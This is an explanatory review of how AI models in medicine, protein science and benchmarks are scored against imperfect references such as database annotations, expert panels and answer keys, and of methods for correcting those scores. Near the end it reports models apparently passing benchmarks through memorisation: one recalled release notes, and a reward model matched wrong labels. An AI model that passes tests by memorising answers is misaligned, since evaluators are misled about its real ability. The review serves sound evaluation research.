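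| Unrelated variation in the second feature | Weight on the health-related feature | Typical error in age | Correlation between gap and health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model does not use the second feature | 100% | 3.0 years | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 50% | 2.1 years | 0.71 |
| 1 year | 10% | 0.9 years | 0.32 |

The most accurate model in the table has the least informative gap, because training has taught it to ignore the effects of health.

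*MRI signatures of brain age and disease over the lifespan* (Bashyam, Erus and colleagues, 2020), a study of scans from 14,468 people, compared networks that fitted age closely with networks that fitted it moderately well. The moderately fitted networks better separated healthy people from patients with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. But when a model's errors come from blurred scans or too little training data, removing them should make the gap between predicted and actual age a clearer sign of health. Researchers therefore cannot tell from accuracy which model has the more useful gap, and have to compare the gaps with later illness or death.

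Even a gap that predicts illness may not measure the speed of ageing. In *Individual variations in 'brain age' relate to early-life factors more than to longitudinal brain change*, Vidal-Pineiro, Wang and colleagues (2021) used repeated scans of the same people and found that those whose brains looked old for their age were not losing brain tissue noticeably faster than others. The gap was related to birth weight, which suggests that some brains look older throughout adult life. A person with a gap of +5 years at 62 may have had about the same gap at 40.

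The association between age gaps and health is confirmed for groups of people, but it is still unclear what the gap measures. Researchers can use a birth certificate to measure the size of the model's error, but they have no comparable record of the "biological age" that the error is supposed to reveal.

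## Proteins: disagreement with experiments and with annotation databases

Predictions about proteins are easier to check than estimates of biological age, because researchers can measure a protein's shape and function in several ways. A *protein* is a chain of amino acids, called *residues*, that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. A *missense variant* is a change in a gene that replaces one residue with another, which may have no effect or cause disease. AI models predict protein structures, the effects of variants and the functions of particular residues. Researchers score the models against published structures, expert classifications and database annotations, all of which have errors or gaps.

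### Structures that researchers fitted to data

A published structure is itself a model that researchers fit to measurements. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and use the scattered rays to calculate an *electron density map*. They position the atoms to fill the dense regions of the map. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they place the dissolved protein in a strong magnetic field and record signals from its atoms. Some of the signals show which atoms are close together, and software searches for structures that fit this information. The result is usually an *ensemble* of about 20 slightly different structures.

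If a prediction differs from the published structure, either could be wrong. But both are proposals about where the atoms are, so researchers can compare each with the original measurements.

DeepMind's AlphaFold2 made such comparisons necessary in 2020, when it far outperformed other methods in CASP14, a structure-prediction competition. Its median score was 92.4, where 100 is a perfect match with the experimental structure. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70, and two of those were for proteins studied with NMR. In *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, Fowler and Williamson (2022) considered whether the NMR structures might be poor, or whether proteins might have different shapes in solution than in the crystals AlphaFold2 had learned from.

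They used a program called ANSURR, which calculates how rigid each part of a proposed structure should be and compares the result with the rigidity implied by the protein's *chemical shifts*, the frequencies at which its atoms respond in the magnetic field. For the competition protein T1027, the NMR structure fitted the chemical shifts better than any team's prediction. For T1029, no prediction scored above 45 in the competition, but 51% of the predictions fitted the chemical shifts better than the best NMR structure did.

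Researchers who reanalyzed the T1029 recordings found many signals that the original analysis had missed. They used these to calculate a new structure, which closely resembled AlphaFold2's. The resemblance alone is weak evidence because the predictions had guided their work, but the missed signals show that the original structure was based on incomplete data.

Fowler and Williamson then compared AlphaFold2 and NMR structures of 904 human proteins, scoring them from 0 to 200. AlphaFold2 structures scored 28 points higher on average. They led by at least 50 points for 273 proteins (30%), while the NMR structures led by that much for 22 (2%). AlphaFold2's confidence also tended to be lower for those 22. Its average lead fell to 2 points when they used only the best structure in each NMR ensemble, but choosing that structure by the same score favours NMR.

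AlphaFold2 did better largely because it included hydrogen bonds that hold parts of a protein together and that NMR structures often lack. A structure could have the right rigidity but the wrong shape, so ANSURR alone cannot show which structure is more accurate. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* tests accuracy more directly, using NMR data on the distances between atoms and the directions of bonds. For small, fairly rigid proteins, AlphaFold's models fitted these data as well as or better than structures that experts had calculated from the same data.

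### Confident predictions that were wrong

Crystal structures are harder to improve on. Some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the published crystal structures, since parts of the density maps are unclear. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this with 102 density maps that they had calculated using AlphaFold predictions but not the published structures. Any bias should therefore have favoured AlphaFold, but the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures.

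Some difference is normal because a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of crystal structures of the same protein. They measured distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

| | AlphaFold and a crystal structure | Two crystal structures |
|---|---|---|
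| Median difference in the position of a residue | 0.6 Å | 0.3 Å |
| Residues more than 2 Å apart | 10% | 5% |
| Side chains in clearly different positions | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly conflict with the density map | 7% | 2% |

The first two AlphaFold figures cover only residues for which its confidence score was very high, above 90 out of 100. The figures for side chains, the parts of amino acids that branch off the main chain, also include residues with moderate confidence scores. An error of 2 Å may not matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug into a protein.

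AlphaFold disagreed with the published structures on 20% of side chains. The map clearly ruled out AlphaFold's position for 7% of all side chains, and the test did not establish which position was right for the other 13%. A comparison with the published structures alone would have counted all 20% as AlphaFold's errors.

Crystallographers had adjusted the published structures to fit the same X-ray data, so their closer fit is unsurprising. Where the electron density map is clear, however, that fit is a good reason to prefer the published structure. AlphaFold did better against NMR structures partly because they are generally less accurate than crystal structures. Its predictions leave out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that can change a protein's shape.

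Researchers can also check predictions for proteins that have no published structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes an experiment with *cross-links*, chemical bridges that can join two residues only if they are close enough. AlphaFold's high-confidence models were consistent with 92% of the cross-links within these proteins. Published structures are consistent with between 89% and 99% of cross-links. This suggests that AlphaFold's overall shapes are usually right, although cross-links are too long to reveal most errors of a few ångströms.

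A later review, *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*, reports a slowly growing number of cases in which experiments contradict high-confidence predictions. AlphaFold sometimes models proteins as too rigid, and it usually predicts only one shape for a protein that has several. High confidence is therefore useful evidence about a structure, but disputed details still need to be checked by experiment.

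### Harmful and harmless variants

The usual reference for variants is ClinVar, a public database to which laboratories and expert panels submit classifications such as "benign" and "pathogenic". It has clinically validated classifications for more than 80,000 variants, according to *AlphaMissenseR*, a paper on software for exploring variant predictions. That is roughly a thousandth of the 71 million possible missense variants in human genes.

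In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Jonathan Frazer and colleagues introduced EVE, a model that learns without any expert classifications. For each human protein, EVE learns from related sequences in many species which combinations of amino acids are likely to occur. It then estimates

score = log(probability of the normal sequence) − log(probability of the variant sequence).

A high score means that the variant makes the sequence much less like those found in nature, which suggests that it harms the protein.

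Jun Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed in 2023 with AlphaMissense, which builds on AlphaFold2. They trained it to treat variants common in people or other primates as benign, and variants that nobody has observed as pathogenic. These labels are approximate, because a harmless variant may be absent from the data by chance. They then chose AlphaMissense's cut-offs so that 90% of its confident classifications would match ClinVar. Errors in ClinVar could therefore affect these cut-offs, even though they did not train AlphaMissense on ClinVar's labels.

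ClinVar's classifications vary in quality, from a single laboratory's report to an expert panel's judgement, and they change as evidence accumulates. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants*, a study of inherited eye diseases, therefore describes its results as agreement with ClinVar at one point in time rather than as accuracy.

A model's apparent performance can depend on the database used to test it. *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context* looked at variants of CFTR, the gene responsible for cystic fibrosis. AlphaMissense did worse against ClinVar's CFTR classifications than against CFTR2, a database devoted to that gene. The study attributes the lower score to poorer data in ClinVar. But it left out variants whose effects were unknown and those that AlphaMissense classified as ambiguous.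 Leaving out a model's uncertain answers usually raises its score, so these exclusions may explain why another group reached a less favourable conclusion with CFTR2.

### When the experts have used prediction tools

Experts often use prediction software to help classify a variant. Many laboratories follow guidelines that allow such predictions as supporting evidence. If researchers then score the same software against those classifications, they are partly comparing it with itself.

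Suppose experts have little evidence about 300 variants and follow an older tool on all of them. The tool classifies 80% of the variants correctly but matches 100% of the experts' labels. By the agreement formula for independent errors, a new model that classifies 90% correctly matches only 74% of the labels, so the better model looks much worse. The effect should be smaller in practice, because experts normally use a prediction as only one part of the evidence.

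A model trained without expert labels can still share the experts' errors. EVE treats a change as suspicious if related species rarely have it. Many older tools that experts use do the same, so they could mislead the experts in the same cases where EVE is wrong. AlphaMissense and the experts both take the fact that a variant is common as evidence that it is harmless, so their errors could overlap too.

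Laboratory scans can check a model without relying on the experts' classifications. Researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, each with one changed residue, and put them into cells. They measure how well each version works, for example by how fast the cells grow. Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, compared AlphaMissense and 38 other predictors with such scans and found that AlphaMissense matched the scans better than earlier predictors did.

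The ranking of models depends on the reference. *Making sense of missense*, a review of variant predictors, describes an evaluation by Livesey and colleagues. On laboratory scans of 36 proteins, AlphaMissense came second to CPT, another model that does not learn from clinical labels. On clinical data, it came third, behind SNPred and MetaRNN, which both learned from labelled variants.

Circularity would produce this pattern, because models that learn from experts' labels can also learn the experts' habits. But those models may also be better at predicting disease, which is not quite what the scans measure. A variant could stop a protein from working in a laboratory cell without making a person ill, or cause disease through an effect that the scan misses. Livesey and colleagues had not checked that the scans matched clinical labels, which keeps the scans separate from the labels but leaves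 open how relevant each scan is to patients.

### Scoring features against Swiss-Prot

Database annotations are also used to study what a model has learned. *Protein language models* train on millions of protein sequences by predicting amino acids that researchers have hidden. Their internal activations contain information about structure and function, but a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of simpler features:

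x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations for one residue, b is a constant, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. A feature "fires" on a residue when its strength passes a chosen threshold.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this method to ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta. They turned the 320 activations in each layer into 10,240 features and compared these with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database reviewed by curators. The annotations include binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. They counted a feature as matching an annotation if its F1, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5 both on the proteins they used to find the match and on a separate set.

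Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. When ESM-2's weights were shuffled and the procedure was repeated, no features matched these biological concepts, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. Still, most features from the trained model matched no Swiss-Prot concept.

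Part of the mismatch comes from how the database defines a site. One feature fired on just two residues in each *tyrosine recombinase domain*, a section of protein that Swiss-Prot marks as hundreds of residues long. Every residue it fired on was in a domain, so its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011 because it missed the rest of each domain. Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raised recall to 1 and F1 from about 0.02 to 1. Their rule suits a feature that recognises a domain by a small part of it, but does not measure whether the feature can find the domain's edges.

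Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used a larger version of ESM-2 and scored features against whole families of related proteins. Many features predicted membership of a family with an F1 above 0.7, the threshold they set for calling a feature family-specific. Others were narrower than the usual biological categories, firing only at the start of a helix (a coiled section of the chain), for example, or only on helices buried inside the protein. Such a feature would score poorly against the general label "helix", even if it detected its narrower pattern perfectly.

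### Missing annotations

Databases also omit many real sites. For example, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 of them by 2025, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work.

Suppose a feature fires on 100 sites and Swiss-Prot lists 60 of them as binding sites. Its precision is 60/100 = 0.6. If 30 of the other 40 are real binding sites that nobody has recorded, the true precision is 90/100 = 0.9. In general, if p is the measured precision and r is the share of apparent false positives that are real,

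true precision = p + (1 − p)r = 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.75) = 0.9.

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, measured r for a real model, Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures in much the same way as AlphaFold3. They trained simple classifiers on its activations to detect whether each residue was part of a helix or a *strand*, a stretched-out section of the chain. They then scored the classifiers against Swiss-Prot and against labels from DSSP, a program that classifies every residue in a known or predicted structure.

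| | Helix | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against Swiss-Prot | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| F1 against DSSP | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Apparent false positives in Swiss-Prot that DSSP confirmed | 90% | 61% |
| All unannotated residues that DSSP gives this label | 36% | 10% |

The last row matters because some apparent false positives would be correct even if the classifier had picked residues at random. About 36% of randomly chosen unannotated residues would be helices, so the 90% figure is strong evidence that the classifier was detecting helices missing from Swiss-Prot. For strands, 39% of the apparent errors remained unconfirmed, and many of those were probably real mistakes.

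Jedryszek and colleagues ran DSSP on structures predicted by AlphaFold. AlphaFold and Boltz-1 were trained on similar data, so they could share some errors. Experimental structures would provide a more independent check.

Jedryszek and colleagues describe scores against incomplete annotations as lower bounds. So does *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model that predicts protein structures. The paper matched 13.7% of the features in one of its autoencoders to Swiss-Prot annotations, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. Measured precision is a lower bound if the existing annotations are correct, but F1 can be too high, because real sites that the feature misses aren't counted as errors if they are unannotated.

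In the binding-site example, suppose Swiss-Prot lists 80 sites, so the feature misses 20 and F1 is 0.67. Counting the 30 unrecorded sites it found as correct raises F1 to 0.86. But if it also missed 80 unrecorded sites, F1 is only 0.62. Researchers can correct a feature's precision by checking the places where it fires, but to correct its recall they also have to look for sites where it did not fire.

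Simon and Zou checked some apparent false positives against other databases. One ESM-2 feature fired on a pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot recorded the pattern in all but one of the proteins where the feature fired strongly, and InterPro, which combines several protein databases, listed a Nudix pattern in the remaining one. Another feature fired on a protein-cutting domain that was missing from Swiss-Prot but listed in other databases. A third suggested new binding sites in bacterial enzymes, which still needed validation.

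These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a false positive is a missing annotation. InterPro also finds many patterns by comparing sequences, so its agreement is not a laboratory test of function. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, searched more systematically, using more than 20 annotation sources and comparing the structures of the regions where features fired. They found at least 491 proteins or regions that appeared to lack a label in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by structure.

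### Features that match no annotation

A feature that matches nothing in a database could represent an unknown biological pattern, a known pattern missing from the database, or an accident of training. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins on which a feature fired strongly, weakly, or not at all, and asked it to describe the pattern. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.72. Descriptions were about as accurate for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

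A successful prediction shows that the description captures a consistent pattern, but the pattern may have no function in the protein. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of a larger protein model. This full set of descriptions is likewise not evidence that every feature is meaningful, because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything.

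Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used physical shape instead of existing labels. They tested whether the curves and twists of the surrounding 21 residues, together with some information about the amino acids, could predict where a feature fires. They compared the results with those from firing positions shuffled within each protein. In one middle layer of ESM-2, 93% of features had a statistically significant link with the shape and amino acid information, while 61% had one with InterPro's labels for individual residues. But a significant link can be weak, so many of those features may still be mostly unexplained.

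Laboratory data can show whether a feature matters to a protein's function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, from 2026, examined features that match annotations such as binding sites. Variants that weakened such a feature at more positions in the protein tended to show a greater loss of function in laboratory scans. The autoencoder was not trained on the scans, so they provide independent evidence that these features track something the protein's function depends on. Researchers could apply the same test to features with no annotation.

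A feature can also work on some data and fail on other data. Researchers had linked one feature of Evo 2, a model of DNA, to *prophages*, which are virus genes inside bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that feature on other genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it fired weakly or in the wrong places.

A feature that matches an annotation well may still have little effect on the model's predictions. Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction in Boltz-1's activations that identified strands with an F1 of 0.78. Strengthening it did not add strands to the predicted structures, whereas strengthening the helix direction did add helices. Boltz-1 may instead store the information it uses to build strands in its representations of residue pairs.

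Adams and colleagues looked for unmatched features that predict a measurable property. They trained a simple model to predict a protein's location in the cell from the features, then examined the features with the most weight. Several corresponded to known signals that direct proteins into the nucleus. If biologists had not already known about those signals, the features would have given them a good hypothesis to test.

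The method also picked up less useful patterns. In an early layer, the main feature for predicting which parts of a protein lack a fixed shape simply fired near the start of the chain, where such parts are common. Another feature, which helped to predict which proteins sit in the cell's membrane, fired mostly on long runs of the amino acid alanine. Nobody knows why these should matter. Adams and colleagues suggest that the feature could reflect biased data, a flaw in either model, or an undiscovered mechanism. Biologists could investigate by replacing the alanines and checking whether the proteins still reach the membrane.

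## Settling disagreements with second readings and independent tests

Re-reading only the cases where a model and its annotators disagree can raise the agreement score but never lower it, because the cases where they agreed keep their labels. Suppose a model and a radiologist read 1,000 scans and agree on 900. A second radiologist re-reads the other 100 and sides with the model on 50, so the researchers change those 50 labels and report 95% agreement. Tossing a coin for each disputed scan would have given about the same figure. If the second radiologist had always sided with the first, the score would have stayed at 90%.

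### Retesting only the disputed cases

The FDA shows what this practice, discrepant resolution, does to its example of 220 patients. The model and the radiologists disagree about nine of them, and a reference standard supports the model on eight. Researchers then change the radiologists' labels for those eight patients and leave the other 212 alone:

| | Original labels | After discrepant resolution | Reference standard for everyone |
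|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients on whom the model matches | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Share of positive cases the model finds | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Share of negative cases the model clears | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Under the "corrected" labels, the model appears to find almost every case of the condition, but it misses about one in seven. Most of the gap comes from six patients whose condition both the model and the radiologists missed. Nobody retests them, so the revised table counts them as healthy.

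The model and the radiologists score the same on the cases where they agree, so the nine retests imply that the model must be right about 8 − 1 = 7 more patients. This shows which did better on these 220 patients, but not how accurate either one is.

Researchers have used the same method to evaluate medical AI. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023), Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues ran a commercial model on CT scans of 3,316 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs. The model and the original radiology reports agreed on 3,221 scans, and readers re-examined only the other 95. Judged against the agreed results and these second readings, the model had found 96.8% of the clots and the radiologists 91.6%.

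Langius-Wiffen and colleagues argue that clots missed by both the model and the radiologists would not have affected the comparison. That is nearly right. If 1% of the 2,588 scans that both called clear did contain a clot, sensitivity would be 93.4% for the model and 88.4% for the radiologists. The model's lead would hardly change, but it would have missed twice as many clots as the study counted.

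Laboratories still retest only disputed samples. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, used a third test on samples where the first two disagreed, and accepted the majority result. Retesting the samples where the first two agreed could not have changed any result, because those two tests already formed a majority.

### Sampling the agreed cases

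The FDA's remedy has two parts. Researchers should settle disputes with a reference standard, and they should apply it to at least a random sample of the agreed cases too. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, work out the arithmetic for 3,000 invented specimens. They retest 200 from each of the four possible combinations of results and scale up:

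| New test | Old test | Specimens | Truly positive among 200 retested | Estimated number truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| positive | negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| negative | positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| negative | negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test's estimated sensitivity is (1,710 + 240) / 2,040 = 95.6%. Scoring it against the old test alone gives 1,800/2,000 = 90%, and discrepant resolution gives (1,800 + 240) / (1,800 + 240 + 30) = 98.6%. In this example the uncorrected figure is too low and the figure from discrepant resolution is too high, but Hawkins and colleagues note that neither is always closer to the truth.

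Their design needs 800 retests, while testing a simple random sample with the reference standard would take about 1,450 to reach the same precision. But a small sample of agreed cases can leave much doubt. If researchers retest 100 of the 900 agreed scans in the first example and find no errors, up to about 25 of the 900 could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports an audit of this kind for a benchmark in which models turn 508 questions into database queries. Reviewers checked every reference query that the researchers had flagged as suspect, a sample of those the researchers had examined but not flagged, and a sample of those the researchers had never examined. They estimated that 17.5% of all the reference queries were faulty, with an interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. Three quarters of the variance in this estimate came from the previously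 unexamined queries.

The researchers had also set a rule before anyone labelled a query. If the error rate among flagged queries was less than 10 percentage points above the rate among examined ones, they would withdraw their claim that the flags indicated defects. This kept them from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

### A fair umpire

A model that outperforms every available method leaves researchers without a reference standard to sample with. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, suggest asking which test leads to better consequences, which is possible without measuring the accuracy of either. They offer three principles:

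1. Look at the consequences in cases where the new and current tests disagree.
2. Settle those disagreements with a *fair umpire*, a further test that can distinguish sick people from healthy ones, though not perfectly, and that favours neither of the two tests.
3. Consider many kinds of evidence as possible umpires, including prognosis, response to treatment, exposure to a cause of the disease and the results of other tests.

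Suppose a model is right in a share s of its disputes with radiologists, and an umpire gives the correct answer with probability u, whichever side is right. The umpire then sides with the model in a share

su + (1 − s)(1 − u)

of the disputes. If s is 0.8 and u is 0.7, the share is 62%. A fair umpire that is right more often than not therefore picks the correct winner, on average, but understates the margin. A coin has u = 0.5 and supports each side half the time, so in this calculation it provides no evidence for either.

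An umpire who shares the first radiologist's blind spots can reverse the result. Suppose the model is right in 80% of disputes, and the umpire is another radiologist who is right 95% of the time when the first radiologist was right but only 30% of the time when the model was. This umpire sides with the model in (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 25% of disputes.

The FDA takes a stricter view than Glasziou and colleagues. It holds that an umpire that is not a reference standard provides little or no usable information about a new test's performance. Much of this conflict disappears once the two aims are separated, because the FDA wants estimates of sensitivity and specificity, while Glasziou and colleagues want to know which test doctors should use. But an imperfect umpire can decide the second question only if researchers have good reason to think it fair, and different kinds of umpire can be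 unfair in different ways:

| Umpire | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later illness | Whether patients turned out to have the disease | Doctors may look harder for illness in people they already suspect |
| Response to treatment | Whether acting on a test's result helps patients | A treatment that helps everyone favours the test that recommends it more often |
| Laboratory experiment | Whether a predicted effect occurs under controlled conditions | The experiment may measure something other than the disputed label |
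| Computer proof checker | Whether a formal proof is valid | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |

Later illness settled some of the disputes about mammograms that radiologists had cleared, but this method works only if researchers also follow up people whose results were reassuring. *Symptom checkers* (2026) examines research on apps that advise people whether to see a doctor. None of the studies in the reviews it covers investigated all participants, or even a random sample of those an app had rated low priority. An app that wrongly reassured people could therefore have scored well. Following up such people takes phone calls and months of work, which probably explains why researchers seldom do it.

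Researchers can run a randomised trial to judge between two diagnostic tests by how patients respond to treatment. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) describes a design in which every participant takes both tests. People whose results agree would get the same treatment either way, so the researchers follow up only those whose results differ, randomly assigning each to the treatment indicated by one test or the other.

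Suppose two tests disagree for 10% of patients, and acting on the better test raises the recovery rate in that group from 50% to 70%. Among all patients, the difference is only 2 percentage points. The number of people a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a conventional trial that randomises all patients would have to follow roughly 100 times as many people as one that randomises only those whose tests disagree. To find those patients, researchers would still have to give both tests to about ten people for every one they randomised.

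*Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (2021) concludes that when the reference standard is missing or imperfect, randomised trials may be the only way to assess a test's clinical value. But these trials evaluate the treatment along with the test. If no treatment works, patients do equally badly whichever test doctors follow, even if one is much more accurate.

Laboratory tests, such as the mutation scans used to check predictions about protein variants, can settle some disagreements between people and models. In mathematics, a proof checker can do the same. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it, but it can settle only questions that people can state formally. If a model classifies a conjecture as true and mathematicians doubt it, a valid proof shows that the model is right,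 but the lack of a proof doesn't show that it is wrong.

Researchers have little formal guidance on when a new test should replace the old standard. For *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (August 2026), White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that dealt with the question. Seven discussed methods and six established a standard for a particular condition. The 13 covered how to show that the current standard is imperfect, how to compare candidates and how to decide whether to accept one. White and colleagues call for formal guidance.

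Five of the six applied studies combined several tests into a composite standard, which can make up for the weaknesses of each test. But the FDA warns that a composite that includes the test under evaluation will tend to favour that test.

### Panels of experts

Researchers who lack a suitable independent test often ask a panel of experts instead. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) reviewed 318 studies that used such panels, nearly a third of which tested software such as AI. The experts judged every case separately in 33% of the studies and discussed every case in 27%. In another 11%, they judged cases separately and discussed only the ones they disagreed on, and in 8% a further expert broke ties. The method was unclear in the rest.

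Panels that discuss only their disagreements share a weakness with discrepant resolution, because they never discuss a mistake that every expert makes. The review also objects to leaving out cases the experts cannot agree on. Those cases are usually the hard ones, so excluding them makes the test look more accurate than it is.

Discussion can still find a good deal that a vote misses. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of AI for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they all agreed. Measured against that consensus, the individual specialists had originally found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the moderate or worse cases. Their majority vote had found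 88.1%, leaving 11.9% that only discussion identified.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist then reviewed the 193 cases where their majority vote differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, were the most common cause, at 36%. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as specks of dust on the lens that resembled disease.

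The better labels also revealed an improvement in the model. When Krause and colleagues gave it sharper images, its ROC AUC for detecting at least mild disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but only slightly against the specialists' majority vote, because errors in the majority labels hid most of the gain. The consensus could still be wrong, since it came from the same three people looking at the same photographs. They could not have found damage that does not show in a photograph, and they did not discuss photographs on which all three had made the same mistake.

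*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an image-recognition model's mistakes on 20,000 photographs from ImageNet, long the standard test for such models. Earlier reviewers had already listed several acceptable labels per picture, but the model still appeared to get 676 wrong. A panel of five reviewed all 676 and judged that in 298 cases (44%) the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label itself was faulty. This raised the model's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining mistakes would be obvious to people.

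Some of the model's correct answers were hard to confirm. It had labeled one yellow car a taxi, although only the color suggested it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of the city's taxis and found the same type of car with the same style of number plate.

A corrected answer key also needs updating when a new model is tested. When Vasudevan and colleagues tested a second model, it gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed, and 92 of those either were correct or exposed a problem with the label. They acknowledge that they never reviewed photographs on which the models had matched a wrong label, so the true accuracy of both models could be somewhat lower than the corrected figures.

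### Errors in the answer key

Language-model benchmarks can end up with wrong answer keys because their writers often look for questions that models fail. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from experts, who had to check that leading models could not answer them. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

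Suppose 5% of the questions that experts submit have a wrong answer key, and models answer 80% of the other questions correctly. Of every 100 submissions, the models then fail 19 of the 95 with correct keys, and all five with wrong keys if they never happen to give the keyed answer. If the organisers keep only the questions that models fail, 5 of the 24 remaining questions (21%) have a wrong key. Phan and colleagues later had experts recheck a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

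Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, confirming 668 questions as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. Some of this gain may come from clearer wording that makes questions easier. Models also helped find and repair faulty questions, which could favour answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

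Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key, and the tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that three developers checked each problem and that Epoch estimated 5% to 10% still contained errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

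In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem was sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, were flawed. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) looked for such tests and found 589 faulty programs, across 74 problems, that the official tests had accepted.

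A model's answer can be wrong even when the reference solution is flawed, so for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists first checked the question and the reference solution. If both were sound, they judged the model's answer and recorded either a model error or a grader error, such as failing to recognise an equivalent formula.

When an answer key is wrong, matching it can be a sign of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, it recalled the software's release notes in its written reasoning. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one reward model, a type of model that scores answers during training, agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. The reward model may have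 trained on the benchmark.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, found that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images the audit had flagged as mislabelled.

Researchers can find suspect items with little effort by looking for questions on which several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 such questions among 1,500 in a test of image understanding. It treats them only as candidates for review, because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

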